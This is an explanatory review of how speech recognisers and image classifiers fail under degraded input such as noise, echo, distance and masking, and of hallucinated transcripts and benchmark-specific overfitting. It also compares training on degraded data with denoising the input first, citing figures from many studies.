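Few tests measure the effect of dropped frames, and GRAPE-Bench is not one of them. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) sampled frames from 200 videos and dropped some or changed their order with a probability of 0.2. The Gemini 1.5 models lost nothing, VideoLLaMA3 lost 0.8%, and ShareGPT4Video improved by 3.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet lost more, which the paper attributes to their relying more on the exact order of events.

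With 200 videos, a change of two or three points can easily be chance, so the apparent improvement probably means nothing. The lack of a loss may mean that the remaining frames contained enough information, or that the model made little use of frame order. In the second case, the model would pass a dropped-frame test and still be unable to tell whether a car is approaching or driving away.

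## How does speech recognition fail in poor sound?

Noise can make a speech recogniser choose the wrong word, much as blur can make an image classifier choose the wrong label. Unlike a classifier, a recogniser has no fixed output length, so it can also write whole sentences that nobody spoke.

### From sound to text

A microphone gives the recogniser a series of air-pressure readings, usually 16,000 a second. Software cuts them into short overlapping slices and measures the energy in each frequency band of each slice. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and energy shown as brightness. A vowel appears as a few bright stripes, and an "s" as a faint patch at high frequencies.

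A neural network called the encoder converts the spectrogram into lists of numbers that describe the sound at each moment. A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it estimates

p(next word | sound, words so far)

and usually writes the likeliest word, until the likeliest choice is a marker that ends the transcript. Whisper, an open recogniser that OpenAI first released in 2022, works this way. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts, from which the decoder learned which words tend to follow which, as well as how they sound.

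By Bayes' rule, the probability above is proportional to

p(sound | next word, words so far) × p(next word | words so far)

Speech recognition depends on two factors, the evidence from the sound and knowledge of the language. A real decoder doesn't calculate them separately, but treating them separately shows the effect of noise. Suppose a customer in a pharmacy asks "where is the bill", and the language factor makes "pill" nine times as likely as "bill". In a clear recording, the sound might be 50 times as likely if the word is "bill" as if it is "pill", which gives "bill" a probability of 85%. If noise covers the start of the word and that ratio falls to 2, the probability of "bill" drops to 18% and the decoder writes "pill". With no usable sound, the ratio is 1 and the decoder relies on the language factor alone, but the transcript still reads as smoothly as in the other two cases.

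The decoder also uses each word it outputs as context for the next one. An invented word makes words that fit it more likely, and a phrase that has appeared twice is likely to appear again, so it can get stuck in a loop.

Some older designs have much less knowledge of language. Wav2Vec2, which Meta released in 2020, has no decoder of this kind. The version tested below assigns a letter or a blank to each short slice of sound, so bad sound tends to produce misspelled or missing words, and the model cannot keep producing text after the sound ends.

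### What poor sound does to the signal

Background noise adds energy to the spectrogram and covers the faintest parts of speech first, mostly consonants. A competing talker adds stripes like those of the wanted voice. The recogniser then has to separate the two voices, and the sound itself doesn't show which one the user wants transcribed.

In a room, echo (reverberation) smears each sound over the next few hundred milliseconds, so one word overlaps the next. Engineers describe a room's echo by its RT60, the time a sound takes to fall by 60 dB, or to a millionth of its power. When a talker moves away from the microphone, the direct sound gets weaker but the echo stays about as loud, so the same room harms recognition more at four metres than at half a metre.

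Clipping occurs when a sound is too loud for the equipment and the equipment cuts off the peaks of the wave, adding frequencies that were not in the voice. A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies below 4 kHz, which removes much of what distinguishes an "s" from an "f". During a gap in the audio, all of the sound is lost.

### Noise from across a room

Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, measured the combined effect of noise, echo and distance. They recorded 15 people reading English sentences in a room without echo and kept 889 recordings. They then used software to simulate how the voices would sound in 14 furnished rooms with one or two sources of noise. The table gives the word error rate (WER) in per cent for the 15 leading systems of the 24 they tested.

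| Condition | SNR | Mean | Best system | Worst system | Mean when the talker moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no echo | no added noise | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 | not tested |
| Across a room | 14 dB or more | 10.1 | 6.7 | 15.1 | 11.5 |
| Across a room | 8 to 12 dB | 20.5 | 13.9 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| Across a room | −2 to 6 dB | 41.3 | 28.4 | 57.0 | 43.5 |

On clean speech the systems are within two points of each other, so a clean test barely helps a buyer choose between them. In the noisiest condition, the worst system makes twice as many errors as the best. That condition is plausible, since Perea Pérez and colleagues put noisy conversation at about 4 dB, which is inside this range.

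Several of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, whose software simulated the rooms, so it matters whether the simulation is realistic. They checked it in one office where they had measured the real echo. The mean word error rate was 29.0% with the measured echo and 27.7% with the simulated one. These results are close, but a single office is limited evidence.

Noise does much less harm when the talker is near the microphone. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) added noise at 0 dB to about 26,000 recordings from Fair-Speech, a collection in which Americans read prompts into mobile devices. The WER of Whisper large-v3 rose from 7.8% to 12.1%, and that of Qwen3-ASR, a newer model with 1.7 billion parameters, rose from 4.7% to 7.4%. The speakers and models differ from those in FFASR, but noise probably does more harm in FFASR mainly because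 echo and distance are added to it.

The harm from noise also depends on the speaker. In another collection, Qwen3-ASR's WER rose with noise at 10 dB from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian ones. Thirteen of the 15 people in FFASR are not native speakers of English, which may have made its accuracy losses larger than they would be for native speakers.

FFASR has only one talker at a time. The nearest evidence on competing talkers is older. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) has 114 test scenarios, including real recordings of dinner parties and meetings. Its scores are not percentages, because each rise in WER is adjusted for the estimated loss of sound quality. Whisper large-v2 scored 3.1 for environmental noise, 34.9 for parties and meetings with microphones close to the speakers, and 40.9 with distant microphones. People at parties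 also mumble and break off mid-sentence, so overlapping voices account for only part of the difference.

Speech Robust Bench also gave early evidence that leaderboard rank can be a poor guide to robustness. Canary-1B, then the top model on a public leaderboard, came fifth for robustness, while Whisper large-v2, tenth on the leaderboard, came first.

### Echo without noise

Echo alone does little harm to good recognisers. In the tests by Ginjala and colleagues, an RT60 of one second raised the WER of Whisper large-v3 from 7.8% to 8.4% and that of Qwen3-ASR from 4.7% to 5.0%. The WER of Whisper small, a smaller model, rose more in *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), from 5.2% to 7.7% on 1,500 pairs of clean and echoing recordings.

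*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reports WER increases ranging from 2.3 points for Whisper large-v3 to 15.5 for Whisper tiny. However, it also reports a WER of 29.0% for large-v3 on clean audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard test on which Ginjala and colleagues measured 1.9%.

The published WER figures may actually be the share of recordings with at least one mistake. The test had 1,600 recordings, and all ten figures are, after rounding, exact multiples of 1/1,600. That would always be true of a share of recordings, but almost never of true word error rates. The software may have treated each transcript as one long word, either right or wrong. If so, echo raised the share of imperfect transcripts from 29.0% to 31.3% for large-v3 and from 54.9% to 70.4% for tiny. The character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of words, rose by only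 0.5 to 3.8 points across the five models, a mild effect in line with the other studies.

Echo may be mild because it spreads speech out without covering it. Goswami added no background noise, and the sentences were audiobook readings.

### Which damage matters depends on the language and the speaker

Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, built a benchmark called WildASR to separate the effects of the surroundings, the speaker and the language. They tested seven systems in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean: Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Nova 2 and Scribe V1. The table gives average error rates in per cent for English, counted in words, and Japanese, counted in characters.

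| Change to the recording | English, read aloud | English, conversation | Japanese, read aloud | Japanese, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 19.9 | 5.1 | 19.7 |
| Reverberation | 9.5 | 31.9 | 15.5 | 45.3 |
| Distance of 4 to 16 metres | 15.8 | 26.0 | 13.5 | 33.7 |
| Landline compression | 10.4 | 20.5 | 6.7 | 29.1 |
| Older mobile compression | 5.2 | 22.9 | 10.5 | 33.8 |
| Clipping | 15.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 | 52.0 |
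| Bursts of noise between stretches of speech | 6.7 | 87.6 | 10.0 | 138.7 |

The strangest results are in the last row, where Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, and left all the speech intact. This hardly affected sentences read aloud, but it raised the error rate sharply for conversation in every language except Chinese, where the rate rose by only 10 points. An error rate of 138.7% means that the systems added at least 39 characters for every 100 that people spoke, because wrong and missing characters alone cannot exceed 100%.

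One bad system can distort the averages. Distance raised the average WER for English read aloud by 11.7 points, but the WER of Nova 2, a commercial system, rose by 65 points, from 6.0% to 71.0%. The average rise for the other six systems was only about 3 points.

The speaker's age or accent can matter more than the sound quality. All seven systems had a WER of at least 18% for English-speaking children, even though the researchers had removed noisy recordings. For regional accents in Chinese, Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 7.5%, while the others ranged from 38% to 63%. Synthetic voices are a poor substitute for real ones in such tests. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 3.7% on synthetic child speech and 21.7% on real children saying the same things.

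People who transcribed WildASR samples had an average error rate of 4.7%, so most of the speech was still intelligible.

### Text that nobody spoke

*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, made hallucination in speech recognition widely known. According to a summary by Ginjala and colleagues, about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented text, and 38% of the inventions were harmful. In one recording, the speaker described falling ill with "viral something". Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a claim that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

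Members of the same team later tested six commercial services on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,342 recordings of people with aphasia with 1,843 of people without it. WER was 6 to 10 points higher for the speakers with aphasia in every service. The researchers also confirmed 56 hallucinations by hand, all from Whisper. Of these, 53 were in recordings of people with aphasia, which is 1.2% of those recordings, compared with 0.2% for the other speakers. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers checked only some of the transcripts.

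Long pauses are part of the reason. In a statistical model that adjusted for background noise, age and other differences, increasing the share of a recording without speech by 50 percentage points multiplied the odds of a hallucination by about 2.9. Aphasia still multiplied them by about 4.5. The transcripts date from October 2023, so the results do not describe the services' current versions.

Ginjala and colleagues tested more directly what decoders do when sound is missing. They compared Wav2Vec2, three sizes of Whisper, and five newer recognisers that pass the sound to a large language model already trained on text. They ran each recogniser on two collections of recordings with noise, echo, added silence or masking, each at three strengths, for a total of 216 runs. The strongest masking silenced 30% of each recording in several chunks. The table shows its effect on the Fair-Speech recordings.

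| Model | WER before (%) | WER after (%) | Words inserted | Share of insertions in repetition loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 11.5 | 57.8 | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.8 | 36.8 | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 8.0 | 38.4 | 10,187 | about half |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 6.6 | 35.8 | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 4.7 | 33.9 | 1,353 | 3% |

Qwen3-ASR came close to the WER of roughly 30% that a transcriber would get by leaving out the silenced words. Wav2Vec2 ended with a WER of 58.9%, but fewer than 2% of its insertions were repetitions, and most were phonetic garble. This supports the idea that loops come from decoders that use their own earlier words.

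Strong knowledge of language cannot fully explain the insertions, because Qwen3-ASR's decoder is a full language model yet inserted far fewer words than Whisper's. Ginjala and colleagues think the important difference is how much a model compresses the sound before the decoder receives it. Granite-Speech compresses it heavily, Canary-Qwen moderately and Qwen3-ASR only a little, and of these three, the models that compress more also loop more. But the three come from different developers and had different training data, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these differences from those of the design. Developers could also reduce insertions by training on recordings with silences that the transcripts correctly leave blank.

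The same study found that Whisper large-v3 inserted many extra words when transcribing undamaged recordings of Indian-accented English. Its insertions equalled 9.6% of the number of words spoken, compared with 3.2% for Whisper small and 1.5% for Whisper medium. None of the five recognisers built on language models exceeded 3.1%.

A few runaway transcripts could account for much of this spike, since 43% of the 495 words inserted across 511 recordings were in loops. With added silence equal to 75% of each recording's length, large-v3's WER for Indian accents fell from 19.2% to 14.5%, while for speakers from England it rose from 7.7% to 30.4%. Small changes to a recording seem to determine whether a loop starts. The larger model was clearly not safer for speakers with Indian accents, but it would be wrong to conclude that an Indian accent reliably causes hallucinations.

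Systems also invent words when speech is very short or interrupted, though this kind of error is less obvious. In Tay and colleagues' tests, one system received a clip that stopped after "so Putin took the" and finished the sentence with a claim about Putin's view of the West. Another received a recording of the word "Yeah" and output an apology that it could not listen to audio files. If a voice assistant can delete files, a decoder that completes "delete" as "delete all" could make it erase files the user wanted to keep.

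### What the word error rate hides

Word error rate (WER) doesn't measure how serious the errors are. If a witness makes a 100-word statement, a transcript that gets ten small words wrong has a WER of 10%, and so does one that is perfect except for an invented ten-word confession at the end. Averaging over many recordings makes such hallucinations even harder to notice, since one in a hundred recordings barely changes the average.

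Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, therefore measured the share of recordings whose transcript contains a hallucination. The language model GPT-4o mini compared each transcript with the correct text and classified the errors. Whisper large-v3 had almost the same WER on US Supreme Court recordings (18.8%) and medical consultations (19.2%), but it hallucinated in 15.4% of the court recordings and only 4.5% of the medical ones. Hallucination also became more common the more recordings differed from clean audiobooks, with a correlation of 0.91.

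A lower WER can come with more hallucination. On one collection of conversational speech, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 15.5% and hallucinated in 7.9% of recordings, while a version of Wav2Vec2 had a WER of 43.4% but hallucinated in 6.2%. In recordings of meetings, however, Wav2Vec2 hallucinated more than twice as often as Whisper, possibly because the judge counted badly garbled text as hallucination.

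Such judgements are uncertain even when people make them. Two human annotators agreed on 71% of a sample of mostly very poor transcripts, and GPT-4o mini agreed with one of them on 60%. Reported rates also depend on how a study defines hallucination. Mei and colleagues counted only wholly invented phrases and found them in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts. Tay and colleagues used the broader measure and found hallucinations in all seven systems, at rates of 21% to 39% for very short English utterances. Because the definitions differ, the higher rates don't show that hallucinations have become more common. SHALLOW, a 2025 benchmark by Koudounas and colleagues, sorts hallucinations into finer categories, which should make studies easier to compare.

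Error rate and hallucination rate need to be considered together. Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate of 154% on very short Japanese utterances but hallucinated in only 9.4% of them. A few very long transcripts presumably raised the error rate. By contrast, Nova 2 had an error rate of 34% on speech that mixed Chinese and English but hallucinated in 68% of the recordings.

WER also depends on whether researchers remove "um", broken-off words and repeated phrases from the text before counting errors. For speakers with aphasia, Mei and colleagues found that Whisper had a lower WER than Amazon's service when they tidied the text as little as possible, but a higher one when they tidied it thoroughly. All six people with aphasia who answered the researchers' question about tidying preferred the tidiest version.

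### Models that reproduce a test's mistakes

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) found that models do not always transcribe what people said, although readers of a published WER assume they do. They studied 11 open models, mainly on VoxPopuli, a public set of European Parliament speeches whose official transcripts contain many mistakes. A model that transcribes the audio should disagree with those transcripts wherever they are wrong.

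To find the mistakes, the researchers looked for places where four of the 11 models made the same correction. This gave 1,113 errors, about 3% of the words, and human annotators had independently marked 93% of them. When testing one of those four models, they used the corrections that the other three shared. The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors. Models with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

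Reproducing mistakes in the official transcripts could explain much of the top six models' lead over the others, which is roughly 0.7 points or more. If 3% of the words in those transcripts are wrong, a model that reproduces 30% of the mistakes scores about 0.6 points better than one that reproduces 10%.

In another test, the researchers silenced spoken numbers, and some models still wrote the exact missing number. The highest rates on LibriSpeech were about 40%. This evidence is weaker because some numbers are easy to guess from context and the rates were only slightly lower on newly published recordings.

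The sound of the benchmark's recordings seems to lead the models to copy mistakes in its transcripts. The official VoxPopuli transcripts regularly leave out the opening "thank you, Mr President", and so do these models, although the words are audible. When a generic synthetic voice read the same speeches, many models copied fewer mistakes. Adding a few seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a parliamentary recording almost stopped the copying in five models, while adding more parliamentary speech did not. In three models, removing one pattern of activity from a single layer of the encoder reduced the copying by 82% to 92%.

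Lebryk and colleagues call this "benchmark optimization" and do not claim to know its cause. The developers may have trained on the test recordings or repeatedly chosen the model version that scored best. In the public release of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the models copied mistakes no more often for those speakers than for others.

This also affects tests of poor sound, because many of them add noise or echo to public recordings. Some models still copied the mistakes after the researchers added noise and echo to the parliamentary speeches, so a good score on a degraded public benchmark may partly reflect familiarity with it. Whisper rarely copied mistakes, so this is less of a concern for the echo studies that used only Whisper. FFASR avoids the problem by using new recordings that its makers keep private. They therefore do not test commercial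 services that run only on the provider's computers, because they would have to send the recordings to the provider.

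## Is it better to train on degraded data or to clean the input first?

Engineers can prepare a recognition model for poor input by training it on degraded examples or by putting a separate program in front of it that cleans the input. When they can retrain the model, training is usually the better choice. Denoising programs can make a recording cleaner and still make a modern speech recogniser less accurate. Cleaning is most useful when there are several microphones, or when nobody can retrain the recogniser.

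### How engineers degrade training data

To make noisy speech, engineers take a clean recording with a known transcript and add a recording of noise. The transcript stays the same, so one recording can yield many training examples. The noise needs scaling to reach the chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If Pₛ is the average power of the speech, Pₙ the average power of the noise and R the target ratio in decibels, the noise is multiplied by

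g = √(Pₛ ÷ (Pₙ × 10^(R/10)))

and then added to the speech, reading by reading. Suppose the speech has a power of 0.04, some café noise has a power of 0.01, and the target is 10 dB. Then g is √(0.04 ÷ 0.1), or 0.63. The scaled noise has a power of 0.004, a tenth of the speech's power, as intended.

Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, measure the power of the speech and the noise only where the recordings are not silent. If half of a recording is silence, including it halves the measured power of the speech, so the added noise is 3 dB too quiet.

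Engineers usually vary the noise and the signal-to-noise ratio from one training example to the next. *Latent-Level Enhancement with Flow Matching for Robust Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) mixes recordings of sentences read aloud with noise from streets, cafés, buses and pedestrian areas, at ratios drawn evenly from −5 to 10 dB. The paper uses these pairs of clean and noisy speech to train a denoiser, but the same mixing works for training a recogniser.

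*SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) needs no noise recordings. It treats the spectrogram as a picture and blanks out random stripes. For a frequency mask, the program picks a random width between zero and a set maximum, then a random starting band. A width of 12 and a start at band 30 would blank bands 30 to 41 for the whole recording. The program picks a time mask the same way, but blanks all frequencies for a short period. In the stronger setting for audiobooks, each recording gets two frequency masks, each up to 27 of the 80 bands wide. It also gets two time masks, each up to 100 steps long, which is one second at the common step of 10 milliseconds.

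SpecAugment cut the word error rate (WER) of Park and colleagues' largest network from 12.5% to 6.8% on the harder half of the LibriSpeech audiobook test, and from 11.2% to 7.2% on a set of telephone conversations. The method also stretches and squeezes the timing slightly, but dropping that step when training a smaller network raised WER by only 0.1 points, while dropping either kind of mask raised it by about one point. The masks made the training data so hard that the network no longer memorised it, and larger networks and longer training then brought further gains. *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) reports that the method also beat older, more elaborate ways of altering speech when there was much more training data.

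These experiments did not measure performance in added noise. A one-second mask can also hide several words that remain in the training transcript, so training rewards the network for guessing words it has no sound for. That is useful when context makes the word obvious, but it could also encourage the kind of invented text that Whisper produces in gaps.

For pictures, a widely used method is AugMix, by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*. For each training picture, the program does the following:

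1. It makes three altered copies. Each copy goes through a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. It blends the three copies into one picture with random weights.
3. It blends the result with the original, again with a random weight, so that the picture does not drift too far from a realistic one.
4. It repeats the process to get a second mixed picture.

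The network then predicts a label for the original and for both mixed versions. Its penalty during training is

ordinary penalty on the original + λ × JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the three sets of predicted probabilities and λ sets how much consistency counts. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the three predictions and measures how far, on average, each one lies from that average. It is zero when all three agree. If there are two classes and the network gives "cat" a probability of 90%, 90% and 80%, the divergence is about 0.009. If the third figure is 30%, it is about 0.19, or 20 times as large. The penalty therefore tolerates small disagreements and discourages large ones.

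AugMix lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean pictures from 23.9% to 22.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar test with tiny pictures, ordinary training gave an error rate of 26.9%. Random chains without blending lowered it to 17.0%, adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty lowered it to 11.2%.

### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar damage

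Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that ImageNet-C also contains, because a network can learn to cope with one kind of damage without becoming robust in general. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed this with two kinds of noise that look similar to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. They trained a ResNet-50 on eight kinds of picture, including salt-and-pepper noise but not uniform noise. It did well on all eight, but its accuracy in uniform noise was only 11% to 14%, compared with 6% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on uniform noise. Leaving out salt-and-pepper noise instead gave the same result.

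A likely reason is that a network learns the simplest method that works on its training data. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise can learn to ignore isolated black and white pixels, but that does not help when every pixel is slightly wrong.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, disputed how general this failure is, pointing out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean pictures and trained it further with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise on half of the pictures. Provided the noise was the right strength, the model's accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions in ImageNet-C rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 0.2 points.

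Rusak and colleagues' averages imply that accuracy rose by 32 points on the three noise corruptions, from about 27% to 59%, but by only five points on other kinds of damage.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) explained the pattern by how similar the training alterations were to the test corruptions. They measured how much each alteration changes a network's internal features on average, then calculated the distance from each test corruption to the nearest training alteration. Across networks trained with 512 combinations of nine basic operations, this distance predicted the error well for 12 of the 15 corruptions (a rank correlation above 0.6). Some similarities are easy to miss. For example, blending shifted copies of a picture looks like motion blur, so training on these blends can prepare a network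 for the blur test even if the training contains no blur.

They then built a new test from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives a ResNet-50's error rates in per cent.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, ImageNet-C | Gain, dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
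| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| Noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Noisy patches and AugMix performed equally well on the familiar test, but the patches lost almost all of their gain on the new test. AugMix kept more than half of its gain, probably because it produces a wider range of images. DeepAugment, which alters images by perturbing the internals of an image-processing network, added further variety.

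Training data can also cover several kinds of degradation with only a small share of examples of each. When Mintun and colleagues mixed noise and blur in the training data, error on noisy pictures stayed low until the share of noisy examples was close to zero. An engineer who isn't sure whether frost or glare will affect a camera can therefore include a little of both.

Training on blurred pictures before sharp ones may also help. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) blurred all the pictures heavily at first, sharpened them in stages over the first fifth of training, and still included some blurred ones after that. This lowered the average corruption error by up to 8.3% on tiny pictures and 4.4% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. They mostly used a small network, so the effect on large current models is unknown.

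### What large and varied data add

Many current models owe their robustness less to deliberate damage than to training on enormous collections of data. To find out whether such a model is really more robust, researchers have to separate robustness from general accuracy, since a better model usually does better on every test. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure for this called effective robustness:

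effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy that the ordinary trend predicts

The trend comes from plotting ordinary models' accuracy on the usual test against their accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose models that score 80% on the usual test typically score 68% on the shifted one. A model that scores 80% and 71% then has an effective robustness of 3 points. If models that score 85% on the usual test typically score 74% on the shifted one, a model with those scores has an effective robustness of zero, even though it does better than the first model on both tests.

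Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. To test natural shifts, they used unedited pictures, such as a new set of photographs collected the same way as ImageNet's, or pictures of household objects in unusual scenes. Most robustness techniques gave no effective robustness on these pictures. Models' effective robustness to artificial corruption correlated only weakly (0.24) with their effective robustness on the new ImageNet-style photographs.

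The new photographs differed in subject and composition, not in blur or noise, so the experiment doesn't show that training on artificial damage is useless in practice. There is no reason why training on blurred images should help a model recognise an oddly placed chair. Drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects were an exception among the natural shifts. On these, AugMix with DeepAugment had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

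Training on much more data was the main thing that helped across several natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. The best models trained this way had an effective robustness of one or two points on new photographs, while a network trained on 300 million pictures had slightly less than zero. When Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. More pictures of the same kind therefore seem to make a model more accurate but not more robust.

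OpenAI's CLIP later showed much larger gains. It was trained to match each of 400 million pictures with its own caption and not with others. The number of pictures, the captions or the matching method could have explained its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports experiments that varied these separately and found that each made little or no difference. Replacing ImageNet's pictures with pictures from YFCC, a large collection from the photo site Flickr, changed robustness substantially. Captions were still useful because they make it easy to collect a huge and varied set of pictures without paying people to label them.

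One remaining explanation for CLIP's success was that the web contains pictures much like those in the tests. For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues took a large web collection, removed pictures that were closer to the test pictures than anything in ImageNet is, and trained CLIP again. Its scores fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test pictures are not the main reason for its success. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), the same group removed whole styles instead. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, which shows that CLIP benefits greatly from having seen pictures of the same general style as the test ones.

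Researchers still dispute whether scale is enough. The case for it rests partly on comparisons with people. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), networks trained on at least 14 million pictures came close to human robustness across 17 sets of altered images, and two exceeded it. On LAION-C, the best web-trained model has since outscored the best people. In Mintun and colleagues' data, which also favour scale, a large network trained on Instagram pictures had an error rate of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the dissimilar corruptions, so its advantage over an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly shrank.

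On the other side, Wang and colleagues compared popular image networks on several corruption tests and concluded that a larger model or training set doesn't necessarily improve robustness. They judged the gains negligible for the computing power required. Newer models still lose accuracy, with all 23 in the GRAPE-Bench video test of November 2026 dropping at least 7.8 points on damaged clips. Strong white noise (a steady hiss) raised Whisper's error rate by 9.7 points in Chondhekar and colleagues' tests, despite the model's vast training set.

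The evidence fits the narrower claim that variety matters more than quantity. Web data contain a lot of compression and blur, so training on more web data helps models handle both. It helps little with damaged data that people rarely upload, such as the output of a failing sensor, so deliberately degrading training data is still worthwhile in those cases.

### What cleaning can do in principle

Speech enhancement means removing noise or echo from a recording. Many programs do this by working on the spectrogram. In MetricGAN+, a widely used denoiser, a neural network assigns each point of the spectrogram a multiplier, low where noise seems to dominate and high where speech does. The program multiplies the spectrogram by these values, called a mask, and converts the result back into sound. Training maximises computed scores that estimate how good the result sounds to people, and does not involve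 a speech recogniser.

Image restoration networks similarly train on pairs of damaged and clean pictures to estimate the clean version from the damaged one. When the damaged picture could match several clean ones, the output depends on how the network was trained. If a blurred digit could be a 3 or an 8, a network trained to minimise the average error per pixel produces a blend of the two, while a network trained to make realistic pictures draws one of them sharply. A recogniser that receives only the sharp picture cannot detect that the digit was a guess.

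A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on all such methods. Let Y be the right answer, X the recording and Z the cleaned version, which a program computes from X alone. Then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Cleaning can preserve the information about what someone said, or lose some of it, but cannot add any. The reason is simple. Anything a recogniser could work out from Z, an ideal recogniser could work out from X by doing the cleaning itself as a first step.

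A denoiser has no evidence about the speaker's words beyond the noisy recording itself. It may have trained on thousands of hours of speech, but a recogniser can also learn what speech is like in general. Cleaning can therefore help only by making the input easier for a particular, imperfect model to use.

In the toy speech detector from the start, the air conditioner added 0.5 to every score. Subtracting that 0.5 adds no information, but it undoes the damage because the detector compares each score with a fixed threshold. No processing of the score could undo the damage from random interference.

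Extra microphones are different because they supply new evidence. A program called a beamformer combines their signals. If a voice comes from one side, it reaches a microphone 10 cm farther away about 0.3 milliseconds later, which is about five readings at 16,000 readings a second. The beamformer delays the earlier signal to match, then adds the two. The two copies of the voice line up and reinforce each other, so the voice becomes louder relative to noise from other directions.

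With M microphones, the voice's amplitude grows by a factor of M, so its power grows by M². If the noise is unrelated from one microphone to the next, its power grows only by M. The SNR therefore improves by a factor of M, which is 6 dB for four microphones. In the toy detector, averaging four microphones with separate interference would cut the error rate at 0 dB from 19% to about 8%. The gain is usually smaller in real rooms, because the same noise reaches all the microphones and echo arrives from every side.

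### When denoising makes recognition worse

With one microphone, a denoiser is of little help to a recogniser that already handles noise well, and can make it less accurate. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) tested this with the small version of SAM-Audio, a recent Meta model that extracts a chosen sound from a mixture. They ran five sizes of Whisper on 824 noisy English recordings and 929 clips from Bengali YouTube videos with traffic, music and people talking while eating. The table gives the average WER in per cent.

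| Whisper version | English, original | English, denoised | Bengali, original | Bengali, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16.1 | 26.6 | 113.3 | 118.8 |
| Base | 10.5 | 21.7 | 112.8 | 115.6 |
| Small | 110.1 | 121.2 | 127.4 | 129.3 |
| Medium | 18.7 | 27.4 | 120.5 | 125.8 |
| Large-v3 | 119.0 | 122.8 | 65.8 | 77.4 |

Denoising raised the word error rate (WER) in all ten cases, but only four are informative. In those four, it added about 9 to 12 percentage points. In the other six, the WER was above 100% before denoising, so the transcripts were already worthless. Large-v3 had a WER of 119% on English recordings that the much smaller base version transcribed with a WER of 10.5%. A wrong setting, such as the output language, seems a more likely cause than poor recognition.

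Islam and colleagues report the recordings' peak signal-to-noise ratio instead of their SNR. This measure compares a recording's highest peak with its average deviation from the clean version. Denoising raised it from 32.3 to 36.0 dB on the English recordings, so the sound became closer to the clean original even though the transcripts got worse.

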